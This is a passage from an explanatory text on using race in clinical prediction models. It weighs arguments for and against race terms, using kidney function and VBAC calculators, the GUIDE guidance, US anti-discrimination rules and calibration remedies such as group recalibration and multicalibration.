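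In the three-disease study, Coots and colleagues treated the race-aware models as correct, which is doubtful for cardiovascular disease. For that disease, they used the Pooled Cohort Equations, which overestimated risk in every group in Southern California. The equations have no versions for Asian and Hispanic adults, so they used the White version for both groups, and their estimate leaves out any gain from predicting those groups' risks separately. For breast cancer, the survey did not record family history, so they assigned it at random, using national rates for each racial group.

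Tests against observed outcomes have shown larger gains from including race, but also losses. In UK Biobank, Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues found that omitting ethnicity from a diabetes model was equivalent to preventing 32 fewer cases per 10,000 Asian participants. In the units of the three-disease study, that is about 47 per 10,000, nearly three times the largest gain in that study. (The conversion is 32 / 0.58 × 0.85, because the prevention program averts 58% of cases and the threshold is 15%.) Khor and colleagues found that adding race to a model of colorectal cancer recurrence slightly lowered net benefit for Black and White patients. Manski's proof does not rule out such a loss, because it assumes accurate risks and a real model estimates them from limited data.

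The calculations also assume that intervening on a case brings the same benefit in every group. If the benefit were 1.5 in one group instead of 1, and the cost were 0.075, the best threshold for that group would be 5%. A member with a 7.4% risk who went untreated would lose 1.5 × 0.074 − 0.075 = 0.036 units, a loss that would be missed if benefits were assumed equal. Coots and colleagues acknowledge that race-aware models could be worth more if benefits differ between groups. They also found that the people correctly selected by models with and without race had nearly the same ages, so counting years of life gained would change little.

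Another assumption is that the guideline's threshold suits the patient. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, recommend labeling the threshold "preference". *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20%. If a patient would want a statin at a 5% risk, and a model's error means they aren't offered one when their actual risk is 8%, they lose 0.03 units. That is six times the loss for someone with the same risk whose threshold is 7.5%. Guidelines with several thresholds, such as the 2026 cholesterol guideline, also create more points at which an error can change a decision.

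Finally, a small average loss can include a large loss for a small group. Asian people made up only 2.1% of the UK Biobank cohort, so their loss of 32 cases per 10,000 adds 0.7 per 10,000 to the cohort average. The share of decisions that change can also be uneven. In the three-disease study, 95% of lung screening decisions stayed the same, but when Landy and colleagues removed race from a different model, 39% of eligible African Americans lost eligibility.

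Even a model that predicts risk well for every group can remove only part of a health gap between groups. In UK Biobank, about 6.2% of Asian participants and 2.0% of White participants developed diabetes within five years, a difference of 421 cases per 10,000 people. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues estimate that using the model that includes ethnicity to refer people to the prevention program would narrow this gap by the equivalent of 48 cases.

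## Should race be put back into the model?

By May 2026, US medical societies had removed race from their tools for kidney function, lung function, cardiovascular risk and vaginal birth after cesarean, while researchers were measuring what models lose without it. *What Medicine Taught Us About Fairness and What It Missed* (2026) cites a count of at least 42 clinical calculators that use race or ethnicity.

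### The case against a race term

In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, the physicians Vyas, Eisenstein and Jones (2020) made the best-known case for reconsidering race terms. They collected calculators from across medicine and asked how each race term might affect patients. The table shows four of these calculators.

| Calculator | Effect of the race term | Feared result |
|---|---|---|
| STONE (kidney stones) | Adds 3 of a possible 13 points if the patient is not Black | Less thorough testing of Black patients |
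| Urinary infection in young children | Makes the risk about 2.5 times as high if the child is not Black | Fewer urine tests for Black children |
| FRAX (bone fractures, US women) | Multiplies the risk by 0.43 for Black, 0.50 for Asian and 0.53 for Hispanic women | Later treatment of osteoporosis |
| Heart surgery | Raises a low-risk patient's chance of dying in a bypass operation from 0.492% to 0.586% if the patient is Black | Fewer operations for Black patients |

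The first concern about race terms is that they steer care away from minority patients. A term that lowers a patient's predicted risk can lead doctors not to order a test, and one that raises it can lead them to judge the patient unfit for surgery.

The physicians also argue that including race in a model treats a social category as a biological one. Different coefficients might make sense if race reliably tracked genetic differences, but people vary more genetically within racial groups than between them. They think racial differences in medical data more often come from racism, for example through the effects of long-term stress on the body. Developers rarely know which explanation is right. In the study behind the calculator for vaginal birth after cesarean, marital status and insurance type also predicted success, but the developers left them out of the calculator and kept race and ethnicity.

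The third concern is that a race term can build past injustice into routine practice, for example when officials use a risk model to grade hospitals. Suppose Black patients die more often at a group of hospitals because the hospitals treat them badly. A race term raises the predicted number of deaths among Black patients, so each hospital's record looks normal. The Society of Thoracic Surgeons, which produces the heart surgery calculator, acknowledged a similar concern about social factors but included race because it predicted outcomes.

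Some race terms also fail on statistical grounds. When other researchers tested the STONE score on new patients, race did not predict kidney stones.

Vyas and colleagues support recording race in research on health gaps, and they do not want doctors to ignore it. For clinical tools, they propose asking whether there is robust evidence for the race term, whether there is a plausible causal mechanism, and whether the term would relieve health inequities or make them worse.

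The race terms for lung cancer and diabetes do well on the first and third questions because they are based on large data sets and raise predicted risk for groups that would otherwise miss useful tests. The second question is harder, because nobody has fully explained why Black smokers have a higher risk of lung cancer than White smokers with the same history. A reader who treats all three questions as requirements would reject a term that makes predictions more accurate and helps doctors find more disease in a disadvantaged group.

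Other critics would replace race with the presumed causes of racial differences in risk. Hernandez-Boussard, Siddique and colleagues (2023), in *Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making*, recommend decision tools that consider structural racism and social conditions. They call this approach "race-aware", but they oppose using race as a proxy for biology. But the social variables tested so far have rarely closed the calibration gaps.

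### Categories that are too broad

A race term gives everyone in a category the same adjustment. *Coarse race data conceals disparities in clinical risk score performance* (Movva, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2023) examines how much variation broad categories hide, using records of 418,000 visits to a Boston emergency department. Patients could describe themselves broadly, as "Asian" for example, or more specifically, as Chinese or Korean, which gave 26 detailed groups within four broad ones.

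The researchers trained models to predict three outcomes: admission to the hospital, death or intensive care within 12 hours, and a return visit within three days. They compared the models' performance for each group on four measures. In 9 of the 12 combinations of outcome and measure, performance varied more among the detailed groups within a broad category than among the broad categories.

Part of this variation would occur even with perfect predictions, because outcome rates differed widely among the detailed groups. But calibration error also varied, and so did the relationship between some inputs and outcomes. For instance, the urgency score that nurses assign on arrival predicted death or intensive care differently across groups within the same broad category. The study covers one hospital, and 83% of its Black patients and 92% of its White patients gave only a broad category.

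These models did not use the detailed groups as inputs, so leaving out race did not protect patients from the errors. The California study of the PREVENT heart equations suggests that adding a broad race term would reduce the errors for some people and increase them for others. Dividing every Asian adult's prediction by 1.18, which would correct the average for Asian adults overall, would reduce the overestimate from 39% to 18% for Korean adults and from 29% to 9% for Chinese adults. But Filipino adults, whose risk the equations overestimated by only 6%, would have predictions about 10% too low.

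### The case for using all the information

Manski, Mullahy and Venkataramani (2022), in *Using Measures of Race to Make Clinical Predictions*, agree that race is a social category and do not claim that it causes disease. They argue that a model should include race if it helps predict illness, just as it should include any other patient characteristic that does.

Their proof concerns a doctor choosing between two treatments, which can include doing nothing. As before, treating a patient with true risk r is worth r − t, where t is the decision threshold, and doing nothing is worth 0. For patients with the same other inputs, the best decision without race is worth max(E[r] − t, 0), where E[r] is their average risk. With race, the doctor can decide separately for each group, which is worth E[max(r − t, 0)] on average. By a standard result called Jensen's inequality:

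E[max(r − t, 0)] ≥ max(E[r] − t, 0)

Adding race to the model brings no gain if it never changes a decision. Otherwise, the gain is the share of patients whose decisions change multiplied by the average benefit of the change for those patients.

Suppose half of these patients belong to group A, with a 1% risk, and half to group B, with a 3% risk, and the treatment threshold is 1.5%. If the model omits race, it estimates everyone's risk at 2%, so the doctor treats everyone, for a net benefit of 0.02 − 0.015 = 0.005 units per person, or 50 per 10,000. If the model includes race, the doctor treats only B, for a net benefit of 0.5 × (0.03 − 0.015) = 0.0075 units per person, or 75 per 10,000. The extra 25 units come entirely from members of A, who avoid a treatment that would do them more harm than good. B gains nothing because its care does not change, so the proof guarantees only that no group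 loses.

The proof assumes that the risks are accurate, that patients do not compete for treatment, and that the recorded outcome is the one that matters to them. It also assumes that race is determined the same way in the clinic as it was in the data. If a study used patients' self-reported race but a doctor guesses it from appearance, the doctor may apply the wrong group's risk. Manski and colleagues acknowledge this problem and leave it for future work.

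### How the two sides answer each other

Manski and colleagues use a two-period model to answer the charge that race terms build past injustice into medicine. In the first period, society can spend money on preventing disease, including by reducing discrimination and poverty. In the second, a doctor sees a patient whose risk is already set. Unequal risks may be a strong reason to act in the first period, but they do not change what is best for the patient in the second.

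The physicians worry partly about how the periods affect each other. If doctors see a racial difference built into a calculator every day, they may start to see it as natural and stop trying to prevent it. This claim is about how doctors and institutions behave, so the two-period model cannot refute it. Neither side measures the effect.

Defenders of race terms also say that accurate risk estimates can reveal unequal care. Manski and colleagues cite the International Osteoporosis Foundation, which notes in its defense of the fracture risk calculator FRAX that osteoporosis treatment differs by race even among people with the same fracture risk. Measuring that gap requires accurate estimates of each patient's risk.

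David Jones, one of the three physicians, responded in The EDU Ledger's *A New Paper Defends the Use of Race in Medicine*. He objects to applying population averages to individuals and asks whether Barack Obama, who has a White mother, should get the same adjustment as someone with two Black parents. Jessica Cerdeña, another critic, calls the economists' argument "so far removed from actual clinical practice that it is entirely unusable."

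The point about individuals applies to every input. Two patients with the same blood pressure can also have very different risks, and doctors still use blood pressure. Jones argues that race is different because using it in medicine encourages people to think that race is biologically real, with effects well beyond the clinic. The economists' calculation leaves out these effects because it counts only the health of the patients being treated.

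Both sides would prefer to measure the factors that race stands in for. Manski expects better data on genes and environments to make race unnecessary, perhaps in 20 years. Jones replies that people have already been promising this for 20 years, and that race is so easy to use that researchers have little reason to look for anything better. The race-unaware diabetes model with ten extra variables partly supports each of them. Its developers looked for substitutes, but the ones they tried were not good enough.

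The sharpest disagreement is over race terms that lower a minority group's predicted risk. Critics object that a lower score leads to less care, while supporters argue that a lower score, if correct, spares patients tests and drugs they do not need. Which side is right depends on whether the group's risk is really lower or only appears lower because cases were missed. This could happen if, for example, doctors have tested Black children less often for urinary infections.

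### A rule that depends on what the prediction is for

Basu, a health economist, argues in *Including race in clinical algorithms can both reduce and increase health inequities* (2023) that neither a general ban nor a general endorsement of using race in clinical algorithms is right. Basu starts from equality of opportunity, the view that people should be compensated for disadvantages they did not choose, such as growing up in a violent neighborhood or facing racism. Under this view, differences that come from people's own free choices are acceptable, and society may reward them.

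The analysis divides models by what they predict and how people use them.

| Type of model | Example | Include race? |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic (the outcome has already occurred) | Does this patient have gallstones? | Yes |
| Prognostic, used to compensate for disadvantage | How long would this patient survive with kidney failure? | Yes |
| Prognostic, used to reward better expected results | How long would this patient live after a transplant? | No |

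In the second case, including race helps identify patients whose circumstances put them in more danger, so they can get a kidney sooner. In the third, including race would lower the priority of patients whose circumstances shorten their lives, penalizing them a second time for those circumstances. A strict utilitarian would include race in all three cases, since it makes each prediction more accurate.

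Basu supported these conclusions with simulations that treated race only as a stand-in for circumstances. The University of Washington's *UW Professor Anirban Basu Addresses 'Algorithmic Discrimination' With New Study* reports that the conclusions held when the simulated outcomes, inputs and race were recorded with errors. But simulations can only show what follows from the chosen definition of fairness, and Basu accepts that other definitions might give different answers.

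Landy and colleagues' counterfactual method for lung cancer screening rests on similar reasoning, since it does not count African Americans' shorter life expectancy against them.

### Kidney function: an estimate that researchers can check

Kidney function is a good test of these arguments because it exists now and researchers can measure it. The glomerular filtration rate (GFR) is the volume of fluid the kidneys filter each minute, adjusted for body size. Measuring it directly is cumbersome, so doctors estimate it from age, sex and the blood level of creatinine, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys work poorly.

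Black participants in the original studies had higher creatinine on average than White participants with the same kidney function. The equation commonly used from 2009 therefore multiplied its estimate of kidney function by 1.159 for Black patients. Its supporters suggested that Black people have more muscle, which produces creatinine, but Vyas and colleagues cite analyses that cast doubt on this.

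The multiplier could matter a great deal near a threshold. US patients can start building up waiting time for a kidney transplant when their estimated GFR falls to 20. A non-Black patient with an estimate of 18 would qualify, but a Black patient with the same age, sex and creatinine would have an estimate of 20.9 and have to wait.

In 2021, a task force of two US kidney organizations recommended an equation refitted without race. *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race* (Inker et al., 2021) compared the equations' estimates with measured GFR. The table gives the median error in milliliters per minute per 1.73 square meters of body surface. A positive error means that the equation made the kidneys look healthier than they were.

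| Creatinine equation | Black participants | Other participants |
|---|---|---|
| 2009, with race | +3.7 | +0.5 |
| 2009, multiplier deleted | −7.1 | +0.5 |
| 2021, refitted without race | −3.6 | +3.9 |

Removing race more than doubled the gap between the groups' errors, from 3.2 to 7.5 units, and reversed its direction. Refitting the equation divided the error between the two groups, as the weighted-average formula implies, but left the gap no smaller than deleting the multiplier did.

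Judged only by average error, the change made the equation's performance less equal across racial groups. But the old equation's larger error delayed care for Black patients, who have high rates of kidney failure, and the new equation leads to earlier diagnosis and transplant listing for them. The task force judged the new equation's accuracy acceptable and concluded that it would not disproportionately affect any one group.

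The new errors can also cause harm. Doctors avoid some drugs or lower their doses when a patient's kidneys seem weak. Manski and colleagues cite evidence that race-adjusted estimates had helped narrow a racial gap in prescriptions of metformin, a diabetes drug. They also cite warnings that removing the adjustment could lead to lower doses of chemotherapy and the rejection of more Black kidney donors. For patients who are not Black, an overestimate can hide early kidney disease, so neither overestimating nor underestimating kidney function is safe for all these uses.

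Measuring cystatin C, another substance in the blood that reflects kidney function, eases the conflict. Equations that use both creatinine and cystatin C, but not race, were more accurate than the new creatinine equation, and the difference between the groups was smaller. Manski and colleagues cite research in which race no longer improved predictions that used cystatin C, and in that case their argument gives no reason to include race. Basu says, however, that some discrepancy between the groups remained. Laboratories also measure cystatin C less often than creatinine.

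### Vaginal birth after cesarean: an outcome that clinicians influence

A woman who has had a cesarean can plan another one or try to give birth vaginally, and the calculator estimates the chance that the attempt will succeed. Its original version subtracted 0.671 from the log-odds of success for Black women and 0.680 for Hispanic women. If the other inputs gave a 70% chance, the estimate fell to 54% for women in either group. Vyas and colleagues ask what a doctor should do for a Dominican woman who is both Black and Hispanic. Applying both terms would lower the estimate to 38%.

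Success here, unlike kidney function, depends partly on clinicians' decisions, because labor often ends in a cesarean when a clinician judges that it is going too slowly or that the baby is in distress. If clinicians make that call sooner for Black women, fewer of their attempts at vaginal birth succeed, and a race-aware model learns the lower rate. A doctor who quotes that rate may then discourage the next patient from trying. As with the hospital admission models, a calibration check would not reveal the problem.

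The argument for removing race is therefore stronger here than for kidney function, but it isn't conclusive. A woman who gives birth in the same hospital faces the same clinicians, so the lower figure could be her real chance there. An estimate that is too high can also cause harm, since a cesarean after a failed attempt at vaginal birth is riskier than a planned one. If clinicians' habits explain the gap, the remedy is to change those habits, but until they change, an accurate estimate would have to reflect them.

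It would help to know how well the version without race is calibrated in each racial group, which its developers did not report. It would also help to compare when and why clinicians end labor with a cesarean in women of different racial groups whose labor is progressing similarly. If such women get cesareans at different rates, the recorded outcome is a poor guide to how often they could give birth vaginally with equal care.

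### Why deleting race may not remove it

Removing the race input can leave race elsewhere in the model. Abdalla, James and colleagues (2026), in *The subtleties of abolishing "race correction" in clinical artificial intelligence*, analyze four situations, and conclude that the obvious fix fails in each:

- The model uses race as an input.
- An input already contains a race correction.
- Other inputs allow the model to infer race.
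- Developers have built a separate model for each race.

Old kidney results can bring a race correction into a model that omits race. Suppose a hospital trains such a model on records from before 2021, with estimated GFR as an input. The old equation's race multiplier has already raised those values by 16% for Black patients. When the hospital's laboratory switches to the new equation, Black patients' values fall although their kidneys haven't changed, and the model may raise their predicted risks. To avoid this, the developers would need to recalculate the old values from creatinine before training.

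It is harder to stop a model from inferring race from other inputs. *What Medicine Taught Us About Fairness and What It Missed*, by Abdalla and colleagues, notes that some AI models can identify a patient's race from a chest X-ray, although people cannot see any sign of it. Jones, one of its coauthors, also cowrote *Hidden in Plain Sight*, so this warning comes from a critic of race correction. Abdalla and colleagues still want to end race correction, but they say that each case needs its own remedy.

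### The GUIDE recommendations

*Guidance for unbiased predictive information for healthcare decision-making and equity (GUIDE)* (Ladin, Cuddeback and colleagues, 2024) is the most detailed attempt at a compromise. A panel of 14 experts in fields such as medicine, statistics, ethics and law met online five times between November 2020 and November 2021. They voted on proposed statements, and the guidance consists of the 31 that at least 75% of voters supported. Two focus groups of patients also gave their views.

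The panel was not neutral about the research, since it included Paulus and Kent, whose distinction between polar and non-polar predictions underlies the guidance, and Sharad Goel, a coauthor of the diabetes studies described earlier. Even so, the panel started from an objection to race terms, agreeing that they encourage people to think of race as biological and that developers should use them only where leaving race out would harm people of color.

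For shared decisions between doctor and patient, the guidance puts accuracy first. It says a model may include race if, and only if, the effect meets three conditions:

1. It is independent of other information that doctors can obtain.
2. It is statistically robust.
3. It is large enough to change some patients' decisions.

Developers may include a race term if these conditions are met, but they don't have to. They still have to weigh the gain in accuracy against the harms of using race, and explain their choice. Ladin and colleagues add that a race-unaware model may often be preferable because even a large gain in accuracy may bring only a modest clinical benefit, as the estimates in the previous section suggest.

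The test is different for rationing, because one patient's gain is another's loss. The guidance says the choice should depend mainly on whether including race reduces disparities. Developers should examine how the model would distribute places across racial groups. Where principles of fairness conflict, the guidance recommends a fair process, with input from those affected and a way to appeal decisions.

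The guidance gives the example of a model that predicts diabetes risk in more than a million US patients with prediabetes. Black patients had about a 35% higher risk than White patients. If a clinic offered a lifestyle program to the quarter of patients at highest predicted risk, Black patients would get 31% of the places under the race-unaware model and 51% under the race-aware one. In this example, the race-aware model is better on both accuracy and equity. The two goals would conflict if a race term correctly lowered a disadvantaged group's predicted risk. The guidance would then tend to advise against using the term to ration care, but could allow it when patients and clinicians decide together.

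The panel differs most clearly from Vyas and colleagues in not requiring developers to know why race predicts the outcome. It does require them to look for label bias, although it considers label bias an implausible explanation for the higher recorded risks of diabetes and several cancers in disadvantaged groups.

Ladin and colleagues think that race terms may damage patients' trust in medicine, but say they know of no direct evidence for this. They recommend telling patients when a model uses race, which would at least let researchers find out how patients respond. In Undark's *Medicine's Move Toward Race-Neutral Risk Assessments* (2026), a physician describes the discomfort of using a heart calculator that asked for race.

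### What the wider evidence and the law add

Few studies have tested what happens to patients when a health system changes its model. *The Impact of Health Care Algorithms on Racial and Ethnic Disparities* (Siddique et al., 2024) reviewed 63 studies, of which 51 were modeling exercises and only one was a randomized trial. Some algorithms reduced disparities, some maintained or worsened them, and some had no clear effect. Researchers had used seven strategies to reduce disparities, including both removing race and adding it. The review therefore supports no general rule for removing or including race.

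US law has taken a similar approach. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination in health programs that receive federal money. In 2022, the Department of Health and Human Services proposed a new section, 92.210, that would explicitly apply this prohibition to clinical algorithms. Manski and colleagues quote the department as explaining that it did not intend to ban such algorithms, and that using race "may be appropriate and justified under certain circumstances", such as finding and addressing health disparities.

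The final rule, issued in May 2024, kept the ban on discrimination and added two duties, which took effect in May 2025. Health organizations had to make reasonable efforts to identify the decision tools they used that took race, sex, age or certain other characteristics as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one. Using a model that omits race could still violate the general ban if it led to discrimination. But the duty to identify tools applied only to those that take these characteristics as inputs, so an organization could meet it without checking whether a model that omits race is miscalibrated for a racial group.

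## How can a gap be corrected, and what does each method cost?

In the earlier worked example, the race-unaware model's expected-to-observed ratio (E/O) is 1.37 for the 1,200 patients in group A and 0.73 for the 600 in group B. The quickest fix would be to adjust each group's predictions until both ratios equal 1. *Against reflexive recalibration* (Swaminathan, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) warns against doing this before finding out why the predictions are wrong. A hospital should first confirm that the gap is real and affects decisions, then check its records before choosing a remedy.

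### Is the gap real, and does it change decisions?

In this example, the 95% confidence interval for E/O is 1.09 to 1.71 in group A and 0.60 to 0.87 in group B. Group A's ratio is 1.9 times group B's, with an interval of 1.4 to 2.5, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap.

The evidence for other gaps is less convincing. *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements* describes a model that predicts deaths among intensive care patients. Its developers marked a racial group for recalibration if the average prediction was off by more than 2 percentage points, and the error for the 895 Black patients was 2.4 points. If about 10% of these patients died, chance alone would produce an error of at least 2 points about one time in 20. The developers also checked several groups, which raises the chance of a false alarm, and did not adjust for this.

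The opposite mistake is to treat a wide interval as proof of accuracy. *A machine learning framework supporting prospective clinical decisions applied to risk prediction* estimated a cancer model's calibration error for Black patients at −0.064, where 0 is ideal, with an interval from −0.134 to 0.011. The researchers judged the model largely calibrated across racial groups, but the data are also consistent with an error twice as large as the estimate.

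Modenesi and colleagues guard against both mistakes by testing a group only if it has at least 100 patients and at least 10 expected events, and by reporting how large an error the data rule out. For small groups, *Model-based metrics* (Miller, Gatys and colleagues, 2021) presents a way to estimate a model's performance with less random error.

The hospital also needs to check calibration near its decision threshold. Its model predicts a risk of either 4.8% or 15% for each person. At a threshold of 7.5%, 200 members of B whose real risk is 8% wrongly miss the intervention, but every decision for A is correct despite A's E/O of 1.37. At a threshold of 12%, every decision for B is correct, but 400 members of A whose real risk is 10% get an intervention whose downsides outweigh its benefits for them.

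A model with an E/O of 1 can still be miscalibrated. In *Three-year cardiovascular risk prediction among people who use cocaine or methamphetamine*, predictions were correct on average for both Black and White patients, but predicted and observed risk typically differed by 1.5 points for Black patients, compared with 0.8 to 1.2 points in the other subgroups.

### Checking the records first

*Critical Appraisal for Racial and Ethnic Equity in Clinical Prediction Models Extension* (Siddique, Evans and colleagues, 2023) offers a ten-question checklist covering problems such as inputs missing more often in one group, unequal follow-up, and labels like cost that stand in for illness. When the researchers applied it to the Pooled Cohort Equations, they could not answer several questions because the developers had not reported missing data or follow-up by race.

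Swaminathan and colleagues show why the right correction depends on the cause of the miscalibration. They imagine a cancer model that is miscalibrated at a second hospital because pathologists there grade tumors differently from those at the first. If both ways of grading are common and will continue, the second hospital should recalibrate the model. But if it is about to adopt the first hospital's method, recalibrating to its old records would make the model miscalibrated for future patients.

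They also describe a real case involving a prostate cancer model. Researchers in the original trial asked every participant about family history, while doctors in ordinary clinics tended to record only striking cases, such as an aggressive cancer in a close relative. A recorded family history therefore indicated a higher risk in the clinics than in the trial. This finding applies to any clinic that keeps records in the same way, whereas a recalibration would correct the predictions at only one site.

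Good measured performance can also mislead. *Paradoxical inflation of prediction model performance measures in minority patient subgroups* (Ladhania, Ho and colleagues, 2026) examined a model of long-term opioid use after surgery. The model's AUC was 0.93 for Black patients and 0.86 for White patients. Among White patients matched to the Black patients on characteristics such as age, pain and other illnesses, the AUC rose to 0.88 or 0.89, so part of the difference came from the mix of patients.

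Incomplete records can make a correction harmful. Suppose the hospital lowers A's predictions to match the 6% event rate in its records. The table compares the outcomes if the records are complete and if doctors recorded only 60% of A's events. As before, one unit is the benefit of treating one person who would otherwise have the event.

| | Records complete | 40% of A's events missing |
|---|---|---|
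| True event rate in A | 6% | 10% |
| E/O against true events, before the correction | 1.37 | 0.82 |
| E/O against true events, after the correction | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| True risk of A's 400 high-risk patients | 10% | 16.7% |
| Effect of no longer treating them, at a 12% threshold | Gain of 8 units | Loss of 19 units |

After the correction, the E/O against the records is 1.00 in both cases, so another calibration check would not reveal the harm. The tests for label bias described earlier therefore have to be done before the correction.

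Raising B's predictions is less risky in this respect. If the records miss some of B's events as well, the correction is too small but still in the right direction. The correction would be too large if the records overcounted B's events, for example through false diagnoses.

Sometimes it is best not to correct a gap. *Developing a COVID-19 mortality risk prediction model* adjusted its model's predictions to match published death rates by age and sex. The team had planned to do the same for patients with particular chronic illnesses, but dropped the idea because they doubted the quality of the published data.

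### Which remedies require a patient's race?

Checking for a racial gap always requires data on race, but only some remedies also require a doctor to know a patient's race when using the model.

| Remedy | Race needed at the time of use? | What the hospital needs |
|---|---|---|
| Add better predictors | No | New measurements and a refitted model |
| Replace the label | No | A better outcome and a refitted model |
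| Recalibrate everyone together | No | Recent outcomes, but the gap usually remains |
| Refit with a race term | Yes | Full training data, including race |
| Recalibrate each group | Yes | Old predictions, outcomes and race |
| Multicalibration | Yes, if race defines any group | Many outcomes in every group |
| Set a different score threshold for each group | Yes | A reliable calibration curve for each group |

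To add a better predictor, the hospital picks a likely cause of the gap, measures it in a sample of both groups, refits the model and checks whether the gap has shrunk. Adding cystatin C shrank the gap for kidney function, but adding neighborhood deprivation did little to shrink the gap for heart disease. If the predictor works, the hospital has to measure it in every future patient.

Replacing the label means retraining the model to predict an outcome closer to the program's purpose. Obermeyer and colleagues did this when they predicted chronic conditions instead of costs. But better outcome data, such as blood test results for everyone, can be expensive or slow to collect.

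A hospital can also fix part of a racial gap without using race if the model errs for a kind of patient who is more common in one group, as the cost algorithm did for very sick patients.

Recalibrating everyone together would not change the predictions in the worked example, because the model already predicts the right total number of events. Refitting the model with a race term could remove the gap, but a hospital that bought its model from a company may not have the data to do this. The hospital can still recalibrate the model's predictions separately for each racial group.

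### Recalibrating each group

The hospital takes past patients whose outcomes it knows and fits this equation separately in each group by logistic regression:

log-odds(new risk) = a + b × log-odds(old risk)

The intercept, a, moves all of a group's predictions up or down. The slope, b, spreads them out or pulls them together. In the worked example, a = −0.84 and b = 0.78 for group A, and a = 0.08 and b = 0.84 for group B. An old prediction of 4.8% has log-odds of −2.99, which becomes about −2.44 for a member of B, or a risk of 8%. For a member of A, the same prediction becomes 4%. Both new predictions are exactly right because the example has only two levels of risk. With real scores, the fitted line would only approximate each group's risks.

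Hospitals with few patients often adjust only the intercept and leave b at 1. For B, this gives predicted risks of 6.9% and 20.6%. The average prediction is now correct, but patients with a real risk of 8% still have a predicted risk below a threshold of 7.5%, so decisions about them would not change.

Group recalibration is race-aware even if the original model is not, because patients of different races with the same original score get different recalibrated scores. As Swaminathan and colleagues note, changing a group's intercept is equivalent to adding a coefficient for race. The ethical objections to race terms therefore also apply to group recalibration.

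The hospital also needs a rule for patients whose race is unknown, and these patients may differ from the rest. In the Boston emergency department records used in *Proportional Multicalibration* (La Cava, Lett and Wan, 2022), 79% of visits by patients of unknown race ended in admission, compared with 31% of all visits. Perhaps some of these patients were too ill to answer questions.

### A test on heart disease risk

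Researchers tested group recalibration on 25,619 adults, using an updated version of the data behind the Pooled Cohort Equations. They fitted a new model of ten-year risk with race and sex as inputs, then recalibrated it separately for Black women, Black men, non-Black women, and non-Black men. They also trained versions with a penalty for differences in error rates between the four groups. For each of two thresholds in the 2019 statin guideline, the table shows the actual risk of people whose predicted risk was exactly at that threshold, with all groups combined.

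| Model | Actual risk at a prediction of 7.5% | Actual risk at a prediction of 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Before correction | 6.3% | 19.4% |
| Recalibrated by group | 7.6% | 20.0% |
| Trained for equal error rates | 4.2% | 43.6% |

At 7.5%, recalibration improved calibration in all four groups. At 20%, overall calibration was good, but some groups had larger errors. Black men with a predicted risk of 20% had an actual risk of about 17% before recalibration and 27% after it (95% confidence interval 19% to 40%). The researchers suspect the data were too sparse, since they had set aside only 2,562 people for recalibration and few of them had high predicted risks.

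Recalibration also widened the differences in error rates. At the 7.5% threshold, the standard deviation of the four groups' false-negative rates rose from 2.0 to 3.8 percentage points. Accurate models usually have unequal error rates when event rates differ between groups, so this increase isn't evidence against recalibration.

The version trained for equal error rates reduced the spread in false-positive rates at the 7.5% risk threshold from 9.4 to 5.4 percentage points. Its AUC was almost the same as the original model's (0.822 compared with 0.827), but its risk estimates were badly wrong. A doctor following the guideline would have reserved high-intensity statins for people at about twice the intended risk.

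### Small groups and new hospitals

A correction is less precise when it is estimated from fewer people. To estimate B's E/O to within about 10%, the hospital would need about 2,100 members of B, but it has 600. With a much smaller group, the corrected predictions could easily be further off than the original ones, for the same reason that separate models for each race overfitted in the colorectal cancer study.

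Some researchers have recalibrated with far fewer patients. *Testing the Transportability of the Psychosis Metabolic Risk Calculator in Canada (Quebec)* describes a local version of a calculator for people with psychosis, with a race term re-estimated from 447 White patients, 54 Black patients and four other groups of 11 to 18 patients each. If 3 of the 14 Hispanic patients had the outcome, for example, the true rate for that group could be from 5% to 51%.

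Even successful recalibration can leave a gap. *Assessing calibration and bias of a deployed machine learning malnutrition prediction model* reports calibration intercepts, which are 0 when predictions are right on average and negative when they are too high. Recalibration moved the intercept from −1.07 to 0 for Black patients and from −1.17 to −0.15 for White patients. Both intercepts ended much closer to 0, but the difference between them grew from 0.10 to 0.15.

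Recalibration can also overcorrect. *The ARIC predictive model reliably predicted risk of type II diabetes* tested three published diabetes models on 1,401 people in an Asian cohort, of whom 7.8% developed diabetes. The Framingham model predicted 2.0% before recalibration and 16.9% after it. The same procedure improved the average predictions of the other two models.

The best evidence that a correction works comes from patients whose data were not used to fit it. In *Evaluation of Diabetes Risk Models Applied to the Prediction of Incident Dysglycaemia*, adjusting the intercept and slope brought both E/O and calibration slope close to 1 in every African and European cohort. A correction will almost always produce this result when researchers test it on the same patients they used to fit it.

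*Cardiovascular disease risk prediction in multi-ethnic Asian populations* tested the White version of the Pooled Cohort Equations, before and after recalibration, in two Singapore cohorts. Recalibration improved predictions for every sex and ethnic group in the first cohort. In the second, the recalibrated version still predicted risk better than the original, but it misestimated risk for Chinese men, Chinese women and Malay women. A correction may lose even more accuracy when it is used in a different country.

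Checking every hospital separately would avoid this problem, but Swaminathan and colleagues consider it impractical. About 5,000 US hospitals have an intensive care unit, and many of these units have fewer than five beds.

### Multicalibration

Correcting each racial group separately can leave errors in narrower groups, such as older Black women. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) introduced multicalibration, which requires accurate predictions in many overlapping groups at once, and proved that it is achievable for any collection of large groups. A typical procedure starts from a model's existing predictions:

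1. List the groups, such as each race, each sex and each combination of the two, and divide the predicted risks into bands.
2. In every group and band with enough patients, compare the average prediction with the event rate.
3. If they differ by more than a set tolerance, add the difference to the prediction of everyone in that group and band.
4. Repeat until no difference exceeds the tolerance.

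The repetition is necessary because the groups overlap. Raising Black patients' predictions also raises the average prediction for women, which may then be too high.

*Addressing bias in prediction models by improving subpopulation calibration* (Barda, Yona and colleagues, 2021) reports the largest clinical test. The researchers adjusted the Pooled Cohort Equations for heart risk and the FRAX calculator for fracture risk, each in more than a million patients. They defined groups by age, sex, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and immigration history. The variance in calibration across groups fell by 98.8% for the Pooled Cohort Equations and 94.3% for FRAX. However, according to *Bias Mitigation Across the Healthcare Artificial Intelligence Lifecycle*, every group had at least 5,000 members, and the researchers did not test the corrections at an outside institution.

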